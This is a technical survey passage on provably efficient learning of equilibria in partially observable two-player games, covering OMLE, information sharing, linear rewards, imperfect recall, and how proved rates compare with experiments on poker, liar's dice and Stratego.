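*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) introduced optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE) for the single-player case, and Liu and colleagues extended it to games. Like the model-based methods for trees, OMLE estimates the chance probabilities, but one set per hidden state instead of one per history. It starts with all α-weakly revealing models of the game as candidates and repeats four steps.

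1. For each player and each pair of deterministic policies, find the highest expected reward that any remaining candidate gives that player.
2. Treat these rewards as the payoffs of a matrix game in which every deterministic policy is one action, and compute an equilibrium.
3. Play one game with the equilibrium policies and record both players' signals and actions.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of all recorded games under every model, and keep the models within β of the maximum.

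After T games, the program returns one of the policy pairs it played, chosen at random.

Step 4 discards bad models quickly. Suppose the light on the lock is right in 60 of 100 games at a point where the player knows the true state. A model in which the light is right 90% of the time then has a log-likelihood about 31 lower than one in which it is right 60% of the time. This gap grows in proportion to the number of games, whereas β grows only logarithmically. Up to logarithms, β is of order H(S²AB + SO), where O is the number of joint signals. This is roughly the number of unknown probabilities, and it is large enough to keep the true model in the set with high probability.

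Steps 1 and 2 make the program explore. If a candidate overestimates the reward for some policy, the equilibrium may use that policy, and the new data are then evidence against the candidate. Under the weakly revealing condition, a candidate that is wrong about untried policies can't keep matching the recorded signals for too long.

Liu and colleagues measure regret by adding up, over all games, the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching to a best response. With probability at least 1 − δ, this total is at most

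poly(S, AB, O, H, 1/α, ln(T/δ)) · √T.

The exploitability gap is the sum of the two gains, so the gaps of the policies played also add up to order √T. After a number of games that is polynomial in the same quantities and proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, a pair of policies drawn at random from the run has a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1/2. The theorem doesn't guarantee a small gap in every game. The T^(-1/4) limit on current policies doesn't apply because the program records both players' actions and sets both policies.

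As written, the algorithm can run only on tiny games. In a five-step game with two signals and two actions per player, a deterministic policy specifies an action after each of 62 possible sequences of signals. Each player therefore has 2^62, or about 5 × 10^18, policies, and the program has to search all candidate models for every pair of policies. The payoffs in step 2 also needn't be zero-sum, since the two players' most favourable models can differ. The program can avoid this second problem by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator may coordinate the players' choices. If neither player of a zero-sum game can gain more than ε by ignoring the mediator, their separate policies have a gap of at most 2ε. Linear programming can find a coarse correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, but the matrix is still far too large. Both 2022 papers leave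 efficient computation as an open problem.

### Learning without the opponent's signals

OMLE requires more than bandit feedback, since it uses both players' signals and actions. Liu and colleagues prove that some such extra information is necessary. There are zero-sum games with α = 1 in which a learner who sees only its own signals and actions has regret of order min(2^L, T) with probability at least 1/2, where L is proportional to the size of the game. This holds even if the learner knows the opponent's fixed policy and everything about the game except the emission probabilities.

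The lock shows how this can happen. If the light is always right but only the opponent sees it, the joint signals determine the state and α is 1, yet the player entering the code still sees nothing. Algorithms for trees work under bandit feedback, but their bounds grow with X, which is exponential in such games.

A learner who can watch a replay of both sides after each game avoids this lower bound. Liu and colleagues give a variant of OMLE for this case that plays the policy with the highest guaranteed reward under the most favourable candidate model. Its total shortfall from the value of the game is at most order √T, whatever the opponent does. Ordinary regret is a stricter measure, and outside trees it can be exponentially large even when both players see the state. The replay result fails if the signals reveal the state only over two steps, because the opponent can interfere in between.

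Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, restricts the opponent instead. The opponent's policy must depend on the learner's last m policies through a fixed rule, and similar policies must lead to similar responses. The learner's own signals over several steps must also reveal enough about the game. Arora measures policy regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy, taking into account how the opponent would have responded to that policy. The upper bound is of order

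H√(Hβ_T·d·T) + mH ln T,

up to logarithmic factors, where β_T is the tolerance in the likelihood test and d, the Eluder dimension, measures how long wrong models can keep producing new errors. A lower bound of order √(dT) shows that the dependence on T can't improve. The algorithm keeps one policy for many games, so that the opponent's response can settle, and changes it early if the data contradict the model behind it. This doesn't give an equilibrium in self-play, because an opponent that is itself learning responds to its whole past and not just to the last m policies.

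### Sharing information during play

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, reduce the computation by assuming that the players have much of their information in common. In one of their examples, all signals and actions become public after one step, so each player's only private information is its latest signal. In another, both players see everything except the hidden state. In a zero-sum game, the rules have to require such sharing, since neither player would volunteer information to its opponent. Sharing also changes the game being solved, whereas a self-play program can use both players' private information during training without changing the game, provided that each policy it returns uses only that player's own information.

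They also require γ-observability, which means that ‖E(b − b′)‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values rather than Euclidean length. For example, a sensor satisfies this condition if it reports the true state with probability γ and a random one otherwise. Liu and Zhang prove that computing an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game is PSPACE-hard under either assumption alone.

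With both, a program can work backwards from the last step, as in a game where the players see the state, but with the public history in place of the state. At each public history, a player chooses a prescription, a rule that gives an action for every private signal the player might have. The number of public histories still multiplies at every step, so the program keeps only the most recent part of each history. Observability justifies this, since recent signals reveal enough about the current state to make older ones nearly irrelevant.

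To learn an unknown game, the program also has to estimate what follows each prescription. A player with ten private signals and four actions has 4^10, or about a million, deterministic prescriptions, so trying them all is too slow. Liu and Zhang instead estimate the distribution of private signals separately from the effects of the actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium with a number of games and a running time of

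(AB·O)^(Cγ^(-4)·ln(SHO/(γε))) · ln(1/δ),

where C is an unspecified constant. Such a bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the game's size.

The bound is smaller than the number of joint histories only for very long games. With two hidden states, four joint signals, four joint actions, γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, and assuming C is 1, the bound for 20 steps is about 16^166, or 10^200, whereas the game has only 16^20 joint histories. The number of joint histories overtakes the bound at about 200 steps.

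The method doesn't cover poker, because it requires the public history to determine the probabilities of the hidden state and private information regardless of the players' policies. In Kuhn poker, the probability that a player who bets holds a jack depends on how often that player bluffs.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a quasi-polynomial bound for players who don't communicate and see only their own signals and actions. It too uses policies that depend on a limited window of recent history. The result doesn't carry over to zero-sum games because it is for potential games, in which one common function captures every player's gain from changing its policy. It also requires each player's actions to affect only its own part of the state.

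### Linear rewards in place of a table

Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that every reward is a linear function of d features. *Towards Provably Efficient Learning of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption and keeps the POMG model with information sets. A learner can then use the reward from one position to estimate rewards elsewhere.

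Features normally belong to a state and the actions taken there, but the player doesn't see the state. Zhao and colleagues therefore construct a composite feature vector for each information set and action. They estimate losses by a form of least squares, and feed the estimates to follow the regularised leader with a "balanced transition" over information sets and actions. For large T the regret is at most of order

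λ√(dH²T),

up to logarithmic factors, where λ is a "balance coefficient". They also prove a lower bound of order √(d·min(d, H)·T). With 100 features and 20 steps, the upper bound is larger by a factor of about 4.5λ.

The number of information sets doesn't appear explicitly in this regret bound. If the bound holds for the best policy in hindsight, a player's share of the gap in self-play falls to ε after about λ²dH²/ε² games. For 100 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.01, that is 4 × 10^8·λ² games, compared with 1.5 × 10^16 for the earlier tree with 20 steps. The advantage disappears if λ is above about 6,000, so it depends on how λ grows with the tree. Linear rewards also don't reduce the number of information sets at which a player needs a policy.

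*Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* replaces the linear formula with more general parametric models. Neural-network methods are even more general, but they usually lack bounds of this kind.

### Players who forget

Dropping perfect recall can save a lot of memory, since a player who forgets details has fewer information sets, but the standard argument then fails at several steps. Suppose again that the first player in Kuhn poker forgets its card after passing, so it has to call a bet with the same probability whatever it holds. One policy passes only with a king and always calls, and another passes only with a jack and always folds. Their sequence-form average always calls with a king and never with a jack, which a player who has forgotten its card can't do. The set of possible policies is therefore no longer convex, so neither online linear optimisation nor the averaging step applies.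 In CFR, the regret at each information set still shrinks, but the sum of these local regrets no longer bounds the player's total regret, according to *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012). *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) gives a game where CFR can converge to policies with no regret at any information set, yet the player's expected reward can fall below the −1 it could have guaranteed by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on a single payoff.

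## Do the proved rates show in experiments?

The proved bounds cover the hardest game of a given size, but experimenters run a few fixed card and dice games and tune each algorithm to each game. These tests can show that a method works, but not whether its worst-case exponent is 1/2 or 1/4.

### Four algorithms on three games

Fiegel and colleagues ran IXOMD, Balanced OMD, Balanced FTRL and Adaptive FTRL in self-play on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, as implemented in the open-source library OpenSpiel. In liar's dice, each player secretly rolls a die. The players then take turns raising a bid on how many dice show a given face, until one challenges the other's bid. The experiments measured the exploitability gap of the average policies, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1.

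The table gives the size of each game for one player and two consequences of the theory. The fourth row compares the bounds on the gap after the same number of games, omitting constants and logarithms. The last row uses the full theorem for Balanced FTRL with δ = 0.05 for each player.

| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sets | 6 | 468 | 12,288 |
| Actions in total | 12 | 1,092 | 24,570 |
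| Most decisions in one game | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| IXOMD's bound divided by Balanced FTRL's | 2.4 | 22 | 111 |
| Games that guarantee a gap of 0.01 | 165 million | 56 billion | 2.9 trillion |

The bounds did not predict performance in liar's dice, where they implied that IXOMD would be far behind. After tuning, all the algorithms performed similarly, except that Adaptive FTRL was a little worse.

The tuning mattered a great deal. With the theorems' step sizes, the measured gaps were barely smaller than the bounds. Fiegel and colleagues therefore ran a separate grid search over step sizes for each algorithm and game, and set the implicit-exploration constant to 0.05 times the step size. For Balanced FTRL, the theorem would set it to 0.6 to 0.8 times the step size in these games. The tuned runs were therefore closer to plain importance sampling.

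Fiegel and colleagues attribute Adaptive FTRL's weaker results to its step sizes, which start very large and fall slowly. They also tested a modified version that performed slightly better than the others on average but has no tight guarantee. In the original, the step size at an information set is proportional to √T/(1 + P̃), where P̃ is an estimate of how often chance and the opponent have led there. The modified version uses 1/√(1 + P̃). If T is a million and chance and the opponent lead to an information set in one game out of three, the original step size, with the same constant in front, is 1,000 times the modified one at the start, 17 times after 10,000 games and 1.7 times at the end.

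### Explicit exploration in practice

Farina and Sandholm tested their algorithm, whose guarantee is only T^(-1/4), on Kuhn and Leduc poker. They compared it with three earlier approaches:

- online outcome sampling, which explores at single decisions;
- neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), where each player trains one network to respond to the opponent's average behaviour and another to imitate its own;
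- a policy-gradient method with neural networks, in two versions.

Over five random seeds, their algorithm had the lowest average exploitability in both games, often by a factor of two to four. To make up such a difference, an algorithm would have to play 4 to 16 times as many games at a rate of T^(-1/2), or 16 to 256 times as many at T^(-1/4).

The comparison with the neural methods is somewhat uneven. Farina and Sandholm's algorithm stores its policy in a table, which works well in a game as small as Leduc poker. They tuned the policy-gradient methods for Leduc, trying 162 combinations of settings for each version and running each five times, but used the library's recommended settings for NFSP. The best average exploitabilities for the policy-gradient methods were 0.42 and 0.45 antes. If these figures are averages over the two players, as in the paper's plots, the better one corresponds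 to a gap of 0.84 antes, or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The algorithm worked well with a surprisingly large amount of exploration. It explores with probability min(1, k·t^(-1/4)) in game t, and Farina and Sandholm chose k = 10 from four values because it did well in both games. The algorithm therefore explores in all of the first 10,000 games, and the probability is still 0.32 after a million. Averaged over those million games, the exploration term alone adds 0.42 of the payoff range to the bound on each player's regret per game. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing after a million games, although the measured policies were the best in the comparison. One reason for the gap is that the average policy leaves out the exploring moves.

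Exploring in proportion to the number of endings did no better than exploring uniformly, but this result is less informative than it looks because neither game is lopsided enough to need the correction. Under uniform play, the first player's least likely path in Leduc still has probability 1/36, compared with about one in a million in the earlier game with 20 chances to stop.

The other result is that performance varied much more when the player flipped one coin before the game to choose between its current and exploring policies than when it mixed the two at each decision, with weights that depend on the path so far. But both rules play every path with the same probability, and the update divides by that probability in either case. As published, the two variants should therefore have the same average performance and the same variation between runs. The difference must come from something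 else, perhaps an implementation detail.

### Why the bounds are so loose

IXOMD's proof allows each of the player's XA losses to be as large as 1. This can happen if the player's own actions alone determine which information set comes up, as in the bandit game behind the lower bound. In a card game, the information set also depends on the deal. A Leduc player's 468 information sets come from combining only 18 betting positions with different cards, and within each position the probabilities of the deals add up to at most 1. The true losses of all 1,092 actions therefore add up to at most 42, which is 26 times less than if each could be 1.

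Two of the four main terms in IXOMD's regret bound grow with this sum. Choosing the constants accordingly would lower the whole bound by a factor of about 5 (√26). IXOMD's predicted disadvantage against Balanced FTRL in Leduc would then fall from a factor of 22 to about 4, even if the Balanced FTRL bound has no slack. In liar's dice, the deal gives a factor of only 6, but the opponent's bids split the probability further.

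The prescribed step sizes are small for a related reason. They have to work in games where one action is only slightly better than another, so that a learner taking large steps would mostly follow noise. Many decisions in real games are much easier. For example, suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds a king and faces a bet, and the opponent always plays uniformly at random. For a run of a million games, IXOMD's theorem prescribes a step size of about 0.0004. The average loss per game, weighted by how often this situation arises, is 1/8 higher for folding than for calling. Starting from equal probabilities, the player needs about 88,000 games to reduce its probability of folding to 1%. With a step size ten times as large, it needs about 8,800.

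Tuning by experiment avoids this caution, but a bandit learner can't tune in the same way because it can't compute its own exploitability. The published plots also don't count games played with rejected settings towards T. A fair comparison with the theory would either fix one rule for choosing the step size in advance or count the games used for tuning.

### Tests of the current policies

There is less experimental evidence on last-iterate convergence under bandit feedback. *The Harder Path* and *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* are theoretical papers. The log-barrier paper conjectures that its constants would be reasonable in practice but doesn't test this.

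Zhao and colleagues tested their algorithm, which has a proven rate of t^(-1/8), on several games with hidden information and report that it was competitive with the baselines. At that rate, its gap would shrink by a factor of only 5.6 between the first game and the millionth. If it performs as well as good methods over a run of that length, it is probably converging faster than its bound on those games.

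In tests on matrix games where players see each other's actions, the 2026 algorithm that solves an estimated game with a log-barrier converged faster than methods that don't use the opponent's actions, as the theory predicts.

The t^(-1/4) limit would be hard to see in an ordinary experiment. Its proof uses a different game for each T, with the unknown number θ shrinking in proportion to T^(-1/4). For T = 10^8, the θ in the proof is about 0.00017, and the lower bound on the root mean square gap is about 0.00004. On any fixed game, an algorithm may eventually converge faster. To observe the limit, an experimenter would have to run the algorithm on a family of games, choosing a smaller θ for each longer run, and plot the worst gap for each run length.

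For the same reason, the slope of a log-log convergence plot for Kuhn or Leduc poker would not distinguish between the proved rates. A steep line would be consistent with both worst-case results, since neither rules out fast convergence on an easy game. A line that flattened out could result from slow convergence, a step size that is too large, or regularisation that never vanishes.

### Importance weights in large games

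The games above are small enough for a table, and importance weights already become large in the biggest of them. Suppose the first player in liar's dice chooses uniformly, and both players always raise the bid by the smallest possible step. The first player then has 12 options at its first decision, followed by 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and finally 1. Its probability of playing this path is

1/(12 · 11 · 9 · 7 · 5 · 3 · 1) = 1/124,740,

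so a loss of 1 at the end becomes an estimate of 124,740. In a game with 100 decisions and ten options at each, the same calculation gives 10^100.

With a table, such an estimate affects only the entries on its own path, and the errors can average out over many games. A neural network uses the same parameters for many information sets, so fitting one enormous target can spoil its output elsewhere. Fiegel and colleagues say this variance may make it hard to combine their algorithms with function approximation. They call for methods with sharp guarantees that need neither importance sampling nor the structure of the tree.

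McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022) removed the importance weights from a neural version of CFR called ESCHER. It divides the work between a value estimate and a fixed sampling policy:

1. A network learns to predict the expected reward of each action from the complete history of the game, including both players' private information.
2. The player whose policy is being updated samples its actions from a policy that stays the same throughout, while the opponent uses its current policy.
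3. At each information set on the path, the algorithm takes the predicted value of each action minus that of the current policy, and adds the difference to the action's regret.

In the Kuhn example used earlier for outcome sampling, the first player holds a king, passes and faces a bet, and both players' policies are uniform. Calling is worth 2, folding −1 and the current policy 1/2, so ESCHER raises the regret for calling by 1.5 and lowers that for folding by the same amount. Outcome sampling changed both regrets by 4 after the player called and won.

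ESCHER's update is correct on average up to a constant factor. With uniform sampling, the situation comes up in one game out of 12, so the average change for calling is 1/8 per game. The exact regret is 1/4, and the two differ by a factor of 1/2, which is the player's own probability of passing. This factor is the same in every game because the sampling policy never changes. Regret matching uses only the ratios between regrets at an information set, so it chooses the same policy with or without the factor. Balanced CFR uses a fixed exploring policy for much the same purpose, but it observes the rest of the game instead of predicting its value.

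However, ESCHER's value network takes both players' hands as input during training, which strict bandit feedback doesn't allow, and any error in its predictions carries over to the regrets. In the experiments of McAleer and colleagues, the variance of ESCHER's estimated regrets was orders of magnitude lower than in DREAM, an earlier neural form of CFR that uses importance sampling. In dark chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, ESCHER beat both DREAM and NFSP in more than 90% of games. These win rates measure playing strength and don't show how exploitable any of the three programs is.

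### Neural networks and exploitability

Regularised policy-gradient methods also avoid long products of probabilities. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) tested one such method, neural replicator dynamics, on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and a four-card version of Goofspiel. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and trained for up to four million steps. The regularisation strength began at 1 and decayed exponentially to one of six final values between 1 and 0. Varying the final value tests the trade-off described earlier between stopping the cycling and staying close to the true equilibrium. The theorems for tabular methods don't give a rate for these networks.

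*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* compared neural methods by exact exploitability on larger games, over thousands of training runs. The games included variants of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, in which players don't see the opponent's moves. Methods based on fictitious play, CFR or repeatedly adding best responses to a pool of policies did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods. The generic methods have weaker convergence theory, so again the methods with stronger guarantees did not do better in practice. The result also depends on tuning, in particular on using enough entropy regularisation to keep the policies random.

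Exploitability cannot be computed exactly in the largest games. In the board game Stratego, for example, nobody can traverse the full game tree to compute a best response. DeepNash, which Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues presented in 2022, learned Stratego by self-play with regularised replicator dynamics and won 84% of its ranked matches against expert human players on an online platform. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues combined self-play with search during the game and reached a clearly superhuman level in Stratego for a few thousand dollars of training. The headline results of both projects measure performance in matches, not exploitability.

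A program that often beats humans can still be highly exploitable, because its human opponents may not find its weaknesses. Researchers can look for these weaknesses by freezing the program and training a new opponent against it. The opponent's winnings above the value of the game are a lower bound on the program's share of the gap. Even if this opponent finds no weakness, a stronger one might.
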